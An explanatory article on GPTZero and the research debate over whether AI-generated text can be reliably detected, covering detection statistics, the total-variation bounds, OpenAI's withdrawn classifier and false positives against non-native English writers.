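# GPTZero and the debate over whether AI-generated text can be reliably detected

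## What is GPTZero, and how does it judge a text?

GPTZero is a commercial AI-text detector, a program that estimates how likely it is that a language model, rather than a person, wrote a given text. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Teachers run student essays through GPTZero, and recruiters, publishers and researchers use it on cover letters, manuscripts and peer reviews. Since early 2023, researchers have argued over whether any program can reliably detect AI-generated text. The dispute matters because a student or job applicant may be accused of using AI because of a detector's score.

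Edward Tian built the first version of GPTZero over the winter break of his final year at Princeton University and put it online on 3 January 2023, about five weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *We don't want to be a policeman of the Internet* that 30,000 visitors crashed the free hosting page within a week. Alex Cui, a friend of Tian's from high school in Toronto, left research on self-driving cars to join as co-founder and is now chief technology officer. In June 2026 Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, agreed to buy the firm for an undisclosed sum. Dina (2026), in *Superhuman buys GPTZero*, notes the irony that the buyer's biggest product helps people write with AI. By October 2026 GPTZero had more than 20 million registered users and $30 million in annual recurring revenue, according to Lichtenberg.

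### The first method: perplexity and burstiness

The original GPTZero relied on two statistics. The first, perplexity, measures how improbable a text is under a language model. The model reads the text from left to right and, at each word, assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next. (In practice models work with tokens, which are often pieces of words.) If a text has n words with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

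perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words, so predictable text has low perplexity. Take four words with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model did as well as if it had been guessing among four equally likely words. If the probabilities had been 1/5, 1/20, 1/80 and 1/20, the geometric mean would have been 1/20 and the perplexity 20.

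In *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*, Tian illustrates this with a sentence that begins "Hi there, I am an AI". A language model would most likely continue it with "assistant", so that word gives low perplexity, while "potato" would give a much higher perplexity. As a rule of thumb, Tian suggests that a text with a perplexity above 85 more likely than not comes from a person, but warns that no absolute scale exists. Such a scale is hardly possible because perplexity depends on which language model does the scoring. A stronger model predicts most human prose better, so it gives the same essay a lower perplexity.

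The second statistic, burstiness, measures how much perplexity varies over a document. Tian gives no formula, but the standard deviation of the sentence perplexities is a natural way to compute it. Suppose the four sentences of one text have perplexities of 20, 22, 19 and 21, and those of another have 5, 40, 12 and 25. Both texts average 20.5, but the standard deviation is about 1 in the first and about 13 in the second, so the second is much burstier.

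Low perplexity and low burstiness suggest that a machine wrote the text. A language model favours words to which it assigns a high probability, and a similar model will tend to assign the same words a high probability, so the text has low perplexity. The model also applies the same rule to every word, so the text has low burstiness. GPTZero's *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?* says that a person can easily write one AI-like sentence by accident but tends to vary wording and sentence construction over a whole document.

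Low perplexity and burstiness are weaker evidence of machine writing than they seem. Both statistics measure only the wording, so a person who writes a formulaic business letter can score as low as a machine. For a while, the company kept the two together as one of seven indicators, alongside a text search and a trained model. It dropped perplexity and burstiness in autumn 2023, so descriptions of GPTZero as a perplexity checker are now three years out of date.

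### The classifier that replaced them

*GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a paper written largely by the company's own staff, describes the present design, which uses supervised learning. The developers gather texts whose origin they know, label each one, and adjust the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels as closely as possible. The program learns whatever regularities separate the groups in its training data, rather than following a rule someone wrote down, such as "low perplexity means machine".

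GPTZero's judgments therefore depend heavily on its training data. The human texts come from public collections. Some of the AI texts do too, and the company generates the rest by prompting models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and open-source developers. The training database holds about 28 million documents, of which 16 million are news and only 234,000 are essays, although the developers can change the mix when they train.

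A classifier can learn irrelevant differences even from a large training set. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods*, found that trained classifiers tend to rely on features that have little to do with authorship when the human and AI texts in the training set happen to differ in them. Adam and colleagues give an example from a collection of scientific papers, in which the human text is all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the AI text has normal capitals and spacing. A classifier could do well on that collection by checking for capital letters, but it would then wrongly flag human papers with normal capitals. The company looks for such accidental differences with statistical checks and by hand, and it uses user complaints about wrong results to decide which kinds of text to collect next.

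For a document of n sentences, the classifier returns three probabilities for the document as a whole (Human, AI and Mixed) and n further probabilities, one for each sentence being AI-written. A single training objective covers both tasks:

L = L_d + αL_s

Here L_d is the penalty for wrong document labels and L_s is the penalty for wrong sentence labels. Each grows as the program gives less probability to the correct answer, and α sets how much the sentences count. If a document is too long to process at once, the program splits it into windows and combines their results. The sentence scores are less accurate than the document scores, and GPTZero advises against treating a highlighted sentence as sufficient evidence. The highlights are meant to locate AI text in a document that the program has already classified as AI or Mixed.

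The Mixed class removes an ambiguity in ordinary two-way detectors. A result of "50% AI" from such a detector can mean either high confidence that a machine wrote half of the text, or an even chance that the text is wholly human or wholly machine-written. With three classes, the first case gives a Mixed probability close to 1, while the second gives about 0.5 each to Human and AI. Confidence is therefore separate from the share of AI text. GPTZero explains a result of "90% AI" as the chance that the label is right, judging by similar documents. It does not mean that a machine wrote 90% of the words.

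Adam and colleagues tested whether the third class, Mixed, helps by training versions of the detector without it. These versions counted mixed documents in training either as AI or as whichever type most of their sentences were. All versions separated purely human from purely AI documents about equally well, but when the test included mixed documents, the version with a Mixed class labelled more of the whole set correctly.

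As a last step before showing users a verdict, GPTZero remaps the classifier's raw probabilities so that low-confidence AI or Mixed verdicts become Human. Adam and colleagues justify this by noting that false allegations harm writers and that most users will never set their own threshold. The company deliberately chose to miss some AI text so that it would accuse fewer people. Outsiders can examine this choice only through the results, because the architecture and its settings are proprietary.

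### The status of polished text

Many people write a draft and then ask a language model to improve it. Adam and colleagues use the label "Polished" for a human document that a model has revised, in response to a single instruction, for grammar, spelling, formatting, clarity or similar qualities. To build training examples, they measure how many characters changed between each original and its revision. They discard revisions that barely differ from the original, since these could lead the classifier to flag untouched human writing. They also discard revisions so heavy that a model could have written them without seeing the draft.

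The paper's scheme makes Polished a subclass of AI, alongside Pure AI and AI Paraphrased (machine text that a model has then reworded), rather than a subclass of Mixed. In one of the paper's examples, a pupil writes about a memoir in clumsy English, with misspellings such as "becacus" and "badily", and a model is asked to improve the spelling and grammar. The corrected version keeps the pupil's argument, the order of the points and most of the sentences. Its correct top-level label is still AI, and only the second-level label records that a person wrote the draft. When the subclass is uncertain, the design falls back on the top-level class, so the pupil's teacher could see only "AI".

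In the company's documentation for software developers, GPTZero's *What do AI subclass categories mean?* instead lists "polished" under Mixed, with a message for users that the text was "originally written by a human and improved using AI". Napier, in *Behind the Scenes*, the company post that introduced the label, also put it under Mixed and described such work as original. The pupil would be much better off under this classification. The documentation names a model from July 2025 as its default, and the paper tests a later one. The company may have changed its scheme between the two, but neither source mentions a change.

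The finer label is not always right. Napier reported that an early version labelled 65% of AI-edited documents as Mixed, 24% as AI and 11% as Human. In the 2026 paper, the classifier labelled 4,175 of 4,631 polished texts (about 90%) as polished, 247 as AI and 205 as human. These texts fit the company's own definition of polishing, which may not cover how a person actually uses a model.

Saha and Feizi, in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, ask whether minimally polished text should count as AI-generated at all, given that the label can lead to false accusations of plagiarism. Better software cannot settle that question, and the answer affects every error rate. Flagging the pupil's essay is correct if polished text counts as AI, but a false positive if it counts as human.

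### Measuring a detector's errors

A detector produces scores, and somebody has to turn them into labels. The threshold is the score above which a text receives the label "AI". Suppose a detector gives five AI-written texts the scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and five human-written texts the scores 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. (These numbers are invented.) The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. Both depend on the threshold:

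| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.75 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

Raising the threshold protects human writers but lets more AI text through. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) treats this tradeoff as a decision for the detector's user. An institution first sets the highest rate of false accusations it will tolerate, then checks how much AI text the detector still catches. The threshold also determines what counts as an error. When GPTZero offered prizes for human texts that version 5.0 of its detector wrongly flagged, the rules required a score of at least 75% AI and excluded Mixed results. A human text that scored 70% would not qualify, though its author might still be questioned about it.

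AUROC summarises the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The invented scores give 25 pairs of one AI text and one human text. The top three AI texts score higher than all five human texts, the fourth scores higher than four, and the last scores higher than three. The AI text therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.88.

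The chance that a flagged text is really AI-written depends not only on these figures but also on the base rate, the share of AI-written texts among all the texts checked. If half of 1,000 essays are AI-written, a detector using the threshold of 0.50 correctly flags 400 AI-written essays and wrongly flags 100 human ones, so 80% of its flags are right. If only 100 of the essays are AI-written, it flags 80 of those and 180 human ones, so only 31% of its flags are right. For the same reason, GPTZero's reading of "90%" as the chance of being correct holds only where the documents, and the mix of human and AI authors, resemble those on which the company checked it.

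People who argue about whether detection "works" can mean different things. The weakest claim is that a detector does better than chance, which only requires an AUROC above 0.5. A stronger claim is that most of its labels are correct over a large and varied collection of texts. A much stronger claim is that a result is reliable enough to justify accusing one person. That requires a very low false positive rate at the threshold in use and for writers like that person, whose style may be far from the average. The base rate also matters, because in a class where nobody used AI, every flag is false, however good the detector. GPTZero tunes its "highly confident" category to an error rate below 1%, but stresses that this is an average, because documents differ so much in tone, length and structure. The company recommends that teachers treat a result as the start of a conversation. It has told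 them not to use results to punish students, but to ask for drafts or an edit history, or to have the student show the same understanding under supervision.

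## Does mathematics rule out reliable detection?

One of the best-known reasons to doubt AI-text detectors is a theorem from March 2023. It limits how accurate any detector can be, depending on how much human and machine writing differ. If they are nearly identical, no detector can do much better than guessing, but the theorem allows almost perfect detection if they are very different. It does not establish how different they are.

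### The theorem

Imagine a list of every possible text, with two probabilities beside each: the chance that a person would write it and the chance that a language model would. Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart these two distributions are. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the field, gives the standard definition:

TV = the maximum, over all sets of texts E, of |M(E) − H(E)|

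Here M(E) is the chance that a machine-written text belongs to the set E, and H(E) is the chance that a human-written text does. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

Suppose that only four texts exist. People write them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a model writes them with probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. The last two texts form the set that best separates the two sources. A machine text falls in this set with probability 0.6 and a human text with probability 0.3, so the total variation distance (TV) is the difference, 0.3.

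The texts that a detector flags also form a set, for which M(E) is the true positive rate and H(E) the false positive rate. Since TV is the largest difference that any set can give, it follows that

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV

In the example, a detector that flags the last two texts catches 60% of machine texts and wrongly flags 30% of human ones. No other detector can achieve a wider gap between those two rates. The argument doesn't depend on how a detector computes its scores, so it applies to perplexity checks, trained classifiers and future methods.

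Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this inequality into a limit on AUROC. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. At a false positive rate of x, the true positive rate can be at most x + TV, and it can never exceed 1. The area is therefore at most

AUROC ≤ ∫₀^(1−TV) (x + TV) dx + TV = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

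The integral covers the part of the curve where the limit is still rising. The separate TV term is the area of the remaining strip, which has width TV and height 1.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible true positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

The last column matters most to anyone who might accuse a student. At a TV of 0.5, an AUROC of 0.875 is possible, but a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of human texts would still miss about half of the AI-written ones. To catch 90% at that false positive rate, TV must be at least 0.89. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) expresses the same limit as a minimum error rate. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, even the best detector mislabels a share of (1 − TV)/2, which is 45% when TV is 0.1 and 5.5% when TV is 0.89.

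Even the best detector may fall short of the AUROC limit. In the four-text example, the limit is 0.755, but the best possible AUROC is 0.675. The best detector's AUROC is also at least 1/2 + TV/2, because some threshold always achieves a gap equal to TV. With a TV of 0.1, the best possible AUROC therefore lies between 0.55 and 0.595. With a TV close to 1, a very good detector must exist, even if nobody has built it.

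### Do better models bring TV down?

The pessimistic conclusion assumes that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text shrinks as language models improve, which the theorem does not show. The abstract of the first version did not separate the theorem from this assumption. It described an "impossibility result", by which even the best detector would do only marginally better than chance against a sufficiently good model. For this to hold, a "good" model must be good at reproducing the whole distribution of human writing, which is different from writing well.

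In the abstract of their 2025 journal version, Sadasivan and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion from the same link between TV and AUROC. They no longer mention impossibility, and the paper's new subtitle is about stress-testing detectors. The abstract now describes "a theoretical framework" connecting AUROC with TV, and insight into the "fundamental challenges of reliable detection" as models advance.

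The assumption has some theoretical support. In its basic training, a language model learns to predict the next word of human text. This reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the human ones. By Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), so if KL falls to zero, TV does too. *Uncertainty in Authorship* relies on this argument and describes convergence on human text as the intended goal of training.

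The KL divergence of a text is the sum of the contributions of its words. Pinsker's inequality guarantees a TV of at most 0.1 only if the KL divergence of the whole text is at most 0.02. For a 500-word essay, that is an average of 0.00004 per word. A larger divergence would not prove that TV is large, because the inequality gives only an upper limit. But even if a model came very close to human writing at each word, the small differences could still add up to plenty of evidence over a page.

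Sadasivan and colleagues also supported the assumption with experiments. One used a toy language simple enough for its true distribution to be known. Another compared web text with the output of several sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In both cases, TV fell as the models grew. This is evidence about models that only imitate their training text. The models behind chat services are trained further, with rewards for answers that people like, and this may move a model away from ordinary human writing even as its answers improve.

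Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, tested whether this happens. They compared three versions of Llama-7B, a small open model from Meta: the original, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version that had then also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a model earns a reward for answers that people, or programs standing in for people, prefer. The researchers gave the output to GPTZero and to Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that works from a language model's word probabilities and needs no labelled training texts. The AUROCs were as follows:

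| Task and detector | Original | Fine-tuned | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Following instructions, GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Answering questions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Answering questions, GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

In the instruction task, the answers improved and became easier to detect after RLHF. An automatic judge preferred the original model's answers to those of a much stronger model 1.1% of the time, and the RLHF model's answers 20.6% of the time. The answers also became more repetitive, with the share of distinct word sequences falling from 0.42 to 0.18.

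The question-answering task, in which many texts mixed prose with computer code, showed no such rise. In the instruction task, part of the rise may come from length, since the fine-tuned model's answers were about three times as long as the original's and both detectors did better on longer texts. The human texts in that task were expert answers to biomedical questions, while the models responded to general instructions, so the difference in topic could also have helped the detectors. Each test used only 100 human and 100 AI texts, and Llama-7B is far weaker than today's models. Xu and Zubiaga's experiment refutes the idea that any improvement in a model must make its text harder to detect, but it does not establish that RLHF always makes text easier to detect.

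The way a program chooses words can also keep TV high. Many text generators discard the least likely words before each choice, so even a model that had learned human probabilities perfectly would produce text with a different distribution. *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) makes this central to its explanation of why human text contains more unexpected words. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) converted texts into points in a mathematical space and measured the distances between them. The typical distance was 0.30 between two model texts, 0.47 between two human texts, and 1.60 between a model text and a human one. These distances are not TV and depend on how the texts are converted into points, but they suggest that the human and model distributions have not merged. The maker of a model can also raise TV deliberately by adding a watermark, a statistical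 pattern that makes its output recognisable.

### More text makes detection easier

Twenty-four days after the theorem appeared, the same computer science department at the University of Maryland produced a reply. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) argued that detection is almost always possible if the detector can examine enough text from the same source. Their example is a social media account that might be a bot. One post may reveal almost nothing, but the detector may have hundreds from that account to examine.

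The reasoning resembles a test for a biased coin. One toss says little about whether a coin lands heads 50% or 55% of the time, but a thousand tosses say a lot. Likewise, if TV for one text is above zero, TV for a collection of n independent texts rises towards 1 as n grows. To see how fast, define the overlap B as the sum of √(M(s) × H(s)) over all texts s. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no text in common. Two standard facts connect it with TV: TV is at least 1 − B, and B is at most √(1 − TV²). The probabilities of independent texts multiply, so the overlap for n texts is Bⁿ. Putting these together gives

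TV(n texts) ≥ 1 − Bⁿ ≥ 1 − (1 − TV²)^(n/2)

If TV is 0.1 for a single text, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595. With 100 texts, TV rises to at least 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.39. With 500 texts, it is at least 0.92, so the best detector has an AUROC of at least 0.96.

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the number of texts needed scales as 1/TV². If TV halves from 0.1 to 0.05, a detector needs about 2,000 texts instead of 500 to guarantee the same result. This rate applies to hard cases, in which the model's probabilities are slightly off everywhere. Detection can take far fewer texts if the difference is concentrated. Suppose a model writes like a person 90% of the time and otherwise produces text no person would write. TV is again 0.1, but a detector needs only 22 texts to have a 90% chance of finding at least one that no person would write, and it never flags human writing.

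The team tested the idea on 500 human passages from a collection of news articles and 500 from Wikipedia, and had GPT-2 write a counterpart to each. A simple classifier that used only which words occurred reached an AUROC of 73% when it judged one text at a time and 97% when it judged two from the same source. The improvement fits the theory but is surprisingly large. If the two texts gave independent scores with bell-shaped distributions, adding the scores would raise an AUROC of 73% only to about 81%. The classifier for pairs may also have had more training examples, since 500 texts can form about 125,000 pairs.

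In another test, the researchers estimated TV from sequences of one to six words and calculated that the best detector's AUROC would rise from 58% to 97%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most six-word sequences occur only once in a small collection. Even two sets of human passages would share few of them, so a direct count would make the sets look far apart.

The researchers also ran existing detectors on increasing amounts of text, and AUROC rose from around 50% to 90%. The abstract of the published version, *Position* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2024), lists GPTZero among these detectors, but the 2023 version describes experiments on ZeroGPT, a different product, and cites ZeroGPT's website. The results are therefore not reliable evidence about GPTZero. Both Maryland teams also found that rewriting AI text makes it harder to detect.

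### When there is only one essay

A teacher who suspects a student usually has only one essay to test. Its sentences can be treated as separate samples, which helps, but they aren't independent because they share a topic, an author and a line of argument. If the second sentence mostly follows from the first, it adds little new evidence. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to dependent samples by assuming that a text consists of independent groups of related sentences. The required number of samples then rises with the size of the groups and the strength of the dependence within them. Detection remains possible in principle for any TV above zero, but a single essay may not contain enough sentences.

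Even if the sentences in an essay were fully independent, their number and the TV for each would not determine how reliable detection could be. For an essay of 25 independent sentences, each with a TV of 0.1, the TV for the whole essay can lie anywhere between about 0.38 and 0.93, depending on whether the differences are spread thinly or concentrated. At the low end, a detector can do clearly better than chance, but at a false positive rate of 1% it could catch at most about 39% of AI essays. At the high end, the theorem would allow it to catch more than 90% at the same false positive rate.

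Collecting more essays from the same student creates another difficulty, because the calculation for n independent texts treats each human text as a fresh draw from human writing in general, not from one person's writing. If 1% of people wrote exactly as the model does, a detector would flag them as often as it flagged the model, no matter how many essays it checked. Chakraborty and colleagues cite the diversity of human writers as a reason models will struggle to match the human distribution, but the same diversity means that some individuals may be much closer to the model than the average person is. A teacher can't pool the essays of a whole class either, because the theorem requires all the samples to come from the same kind of source, and some students may have used AI while others did not.

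The ideal detector in the proof must also know the distributions of both human and machine text. It compares the probability that the model would write a text with the probability that a person would, and chooses the larger. Nobody knows the second probability, and a teacher rarely knows which model a student might have used or with what instructions. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) therefore treats machine text as the output of a mixture of models rather than a single known one. Real detectors must estimate the difference from examples, and more examples bring them closer to the ideal. The theorem concerns a separate benefit, which comes from having more text to judge. The University of Maryland's *Is AI-Generated Content Actually Detectable?* (2023) blurs the two when it explains the result as giving detectors more samples to learn from.

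The article also shows how the two teams could disagree in public while their theorems agree. Soheil Feizi, one of Sadasivan's co-authors, spoke of the difficulty of judging "a random sentence", while Amrit Singh Bedi, from the other team, recommended judging entire paragraphs or documents. Sadasivan and colleagues' theorem covers both cases, because its "text" can be a sentence, an essay or a collection of 500 posts. A longer text usually has a higher TV. Chakraborty and colleagues use the same AUROC formula with the TV of the whole collection. The teams still disagree about how large TV is for the texts people need to judge.

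Good results in detector tests are stronger evidence on that question than bad ones. If a detector catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, then, apart from sampling error, TV must be at least 0.89 for the kinds of text tested. GPTZero's measured error rates are therefore direct evidence on whether the theorem is an obstacle in practice. However, accidental differences in formatting also raise TV, so a high value may not reflect authorship.

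A detector can do poorly even when TV is large, because it may miss the differences between human and AI text. In Xu and Zubiaga's question-answering test, GPTZero had an AUROC of 0.71 on text from the original Llama model, which requires a TV of at least 0.24. Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.91 on the same task and model, which requires a TV of at least 0.58.

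## What did OpenAI's withdrawal of its own detector show?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a free AI-text detector on 31 January 2023 and withdrew it on 20 July. The withdrawal is evidence that this detector made too many mistakes to be useful. Some commentators went further than the evidence supports and concluded that nobody could build a reliable one.

### The classifier and its errors

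OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) describes a language model fine-tuned on pairs of texts about the same topic, one by a person and one by a machine. Pairing the texts makes it harder for a classifier to rely on differences in topic. Some of the human texts came from the data OpenAI uses to train its models. Others were answers that people had written to prompts for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI split each text into a prompt and a response, then had various models respond to the same prompts. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text in Computing Education* (Orenstrakh, Karnalim and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of models at 34, from five organisations.

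OpenAI listed the classifier's limits at launch. It was very unreliable on texts of less than 1,000 characters, did much worse in languages other than English, and was unreliable on computer code. On texts unlike its training data, it was sometimes extremely confident and wrong. It also could not identify the source of very predictable text, such as a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whoever writes it. OpenAI advised against using the classifier as the main basis for a decision and said it was "impossible to reliably detect all AI-written text". The list of primes is enough to make that statement true, so the statement does not imply that ordinary essays are undetectable.

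On a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier labelled 26% of the AI-written texts and 9% of the human-written ones "likely AI-written". According to Orenstrakh and colleagues, that label required an internal probability above 0.98. But if the set held equal numbers of human and AI texts, only 74% of the flagged texts were AI-written, and the classifier would have been badly overconfident.

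Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, of which 100 are AI-written. At the rates OpenAI reported, the classifier flags 26 of those 100 and 81 of the 900 human essays, so about three flags in four are wrong. A flagged essay has a 24% chance of being AI-written, up from 10% before the check, and an unflagged essay still has an 8% chance. More than a quarter of all the essays would have to be AI-written for most flags to be right.

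### Does one failed detector prove a general limit?

OpenAI said it withdrew the classifier because of its "low rate of accuracy". Silicon Republic's *OpenAI removes tool* (2023) quotes Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence in Sydney, who argued that if a company with inside information about its chatbots gave up, there was "probably no hope for outsiders like Turnitin". Turnitin sells plagiarism checks to universities and had added an AI-text detector that April. Futurism (2023) put it more bluntly: "If they can't do it, nobody can." Quill.org and CommonLit, which provide reading and writing lessons, also withdrew their detector, citing the sophistication of generative AI, according to The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023).

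Inside information helps less than Walsh assumes. OpenAI could calculate how likely its own models were to produce a text, but its classifier also had to recognise text from other companies' models. An ideal detector would also need to know how likely a person was to write the same text, and OpenAI had no way to know that.

The test result does not establish a limit either. By the 2023 theorem on detection, a gap of 17 percentage points between the true and false positive rates requires a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.17, but the actual TV could be much larger, which would allow a much better detector. *OpenAI Shutting Down Its Detection Tools Means Nearly Nothing*, an issue of The Cheat Sheet, a newsletter about academic cheating, compares Walsh's inference to concluding that Mercedes must make terrible cars because Yugo closed down.

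Better evidence came from researchers at the University of Kansas, who built a more accurate detector for abstracts of scientific papers. In *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2023) collected human abstracts and had ChatGPT write, complete or polish counterparts. More than 240 researchers and students could not reliably tell the two groups apart, but a classifier trained on such abstracts reached an average accuracy of about 99%. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, that accuracy requires a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.98. The result covers only scientific abstracts and mainly one model, GPT-3.5, but for those texts it refutes the claim that nobody could detect AI writing.

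OpenAI's classifier also did better on these abstracts than on its challenge set. It labelled 71% of the wholly AI-written abstracts "possibly" or "likely" AI-generated, compared with about 3% of the human ones, although it labelled another 29% of the human abstracts "unclear". The 26% and 9% figures therefore describe the classifier's performance only on one difficult collection, at a stricter threshold.

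Six days before OpenAI withdrew its detector, Ars Technica's *Why AI detectors think the US Constitution was written by AI* (2023) quoted GPTZero's founder, Edward Tian, as saying that GPTZero was "pivoting away from building detectors to catch students". He said the next version would highlight the most human parts of a text instead of detecting AI. The Cheat Sheet, which defended detection in general, called GPTZero the worst classifier left and predicted that it would soon disappear. However, the company kept its detector and changed the method that autumn. It also built a tool that records how a person writes a document. Tian told The Daily Princetonian that detection was "like a scan", which the writing record could supplement.

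### GPTZero's own record in 2023

GPTZero's early results varied widely. In the test of scientific abstracts, Liu and colleagues found that it correctly classified 98.1% of the human texts but detected only 24.3% of the AI ones. It detected 42.5% of the abstracts that ChatGPT wrote from a title alone and 8.1% of the human abstracts that ChatGPT polished. Among the wholly AI-written abstracts, it detected 72% in the humanities and social sciences but only 25% in physics. A university using it on such texts would have accused few innocent authors but missed most AI use.

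The review *AI for scientific integrity* describes a 2023 comparison of answers by ChatGPT and by students in 32 university courses. GPTZero missed 32% of the ChatGPT answers, and OpenAI's classifier missed 49%.

Orenstrakh and colleagues found the opposite problem when they tested eight detectors in April 2023, using work that computer science students had submitted between 2016 and 2018, years before ChatGPT. GPTZero wrongly flagged 52 of 114 human submissions, or 46%, compared with 2% in the test of abstracts. The scoring may explain part of the difference. GPTZero then had four verdicts, and the researchers treated "may contain parts written by AI" as a 60% probability of AI, so some of the 52 may have received only that verdict. The texts also differed, and the company was changing its product quickly, so neither figure can represent GPTZero's accuracy throughout 2023.

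In a more famous mistake, shown in a screenshot that spread in April 2023, GPTZero labelled part of the US Constitution "likely to be written entirely by AI". Ars Technica reports that passages from the Bible produced similar results. Tian explained that the Constitution had appeared many times in language models' training data, so the models could generate similar text. A passage that a model has memorised has low perplexity even if a human wrote it.

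Hardly any student essays are famous enough for a model to memorise, so the Constitution example is weak evidence about the risk to students. But legal and academic conventions, or a small vocabulary, can make ordinary writing predictable too.

### Non-native writers

People still learning English are the obvious group at risk of being wrongly flagged. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors, including GPTZero, on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The essays came from a Chinese educational forum and dated from 2020 or earlier. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.22% of them, compared with about 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one. *The Algorithm Grading Your Words*,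 a student's analysis of the published data, gives GPTZero's rate as 51.6%, or 47 of the 91.

The essays that all seven detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, which supports the explanation that they were flagged because their wording was predictable. Liang and colleagues found a related pattern in 1,574 papers accepted at a machine learning conference whose submission deadline came before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, even after controlling for review scores.

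The sample of TOEFL essays was small, so GPTZero's false-positive rate is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The two groups of writers differed in age and task as well as native language, so language may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a detector that wrongly flags about half of any group's essays is unfit for judging that group.

Dropping perplexity as an explicit measure does not remove the risk, because a trained classifier can learn the same association from examples. Turnitin's chief product officer told The Markup that its detector had learned to treat more complex writing as more likely to be human, but said the company's research so far had not found a bias. Taylor Hahn, who taught at Johns Hopkins University, noticed that Turnitin flagged international students more often. In one case, it attributed more than 90% of a paper to AI, and the student immediately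 produced drafts and annotated readings.

Evidence from 2026 is much more favourable to GPTZero. Tuhin Chakrabarty tested detectors on 187 novels by African and diaspora authors, published between 2000 and 2026. GPTZero reports that its detector scored every one as 0.0% AI. This is evidence against a general bias towards flagging such authors, but it only partly addresses the worry about English learners. Unlike a student with a limited vocabulary, published novelists have a strong command of English, and many have written in it all their lives. Editors have usually worked on their prose, and a novel gives a detector far more text than a student's 300-word essay.

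GPTZero reports that in its own tests in November 2026, version 5.0 flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays, none of 914 essays by English learners in American schools, and none of 13,461 texts by non-native writers from five other collections. If those 13,461 texts were a random sample of learners' writing, the true false positive rate would probably be below 1 in 4,000. The 91 essays alone could rule out only rates above about 3%, and they have been public since 2023, so developers have had years to adjust their detectors to them. GPTZero says it kept the American school essays out of training, but doesn't say this about the other sets. The five collections also exclude texts of fewer than 300 words. A low false positive rate also doesn't show that a detector catches AI-generated text, since a program that never flagged anything would have a rate of zero.

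These tests used unaided writing, but learners have a particular reason to ask a language model to correct their English. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* includes a test of human-written abstracts that a model had improved. GPTZero gave the abstracts an average AI probability of 55.5% when Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental had improved them and 19.8% when ChatGPT o1 had. A learner's risk of being flagged may therefore depend on which model corrected the essay, even if GPTZero no longer mistakes plain English for AI text.

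### From classifiers to watermarks

When OpenAI withdrew its classifier, it said it was researching "more effective provenance techniques for text", meaning ways to establish where a text came from. One such technique is watermarking, where the maker of a model does have an advantage over outsiders because it can change how the model writes.

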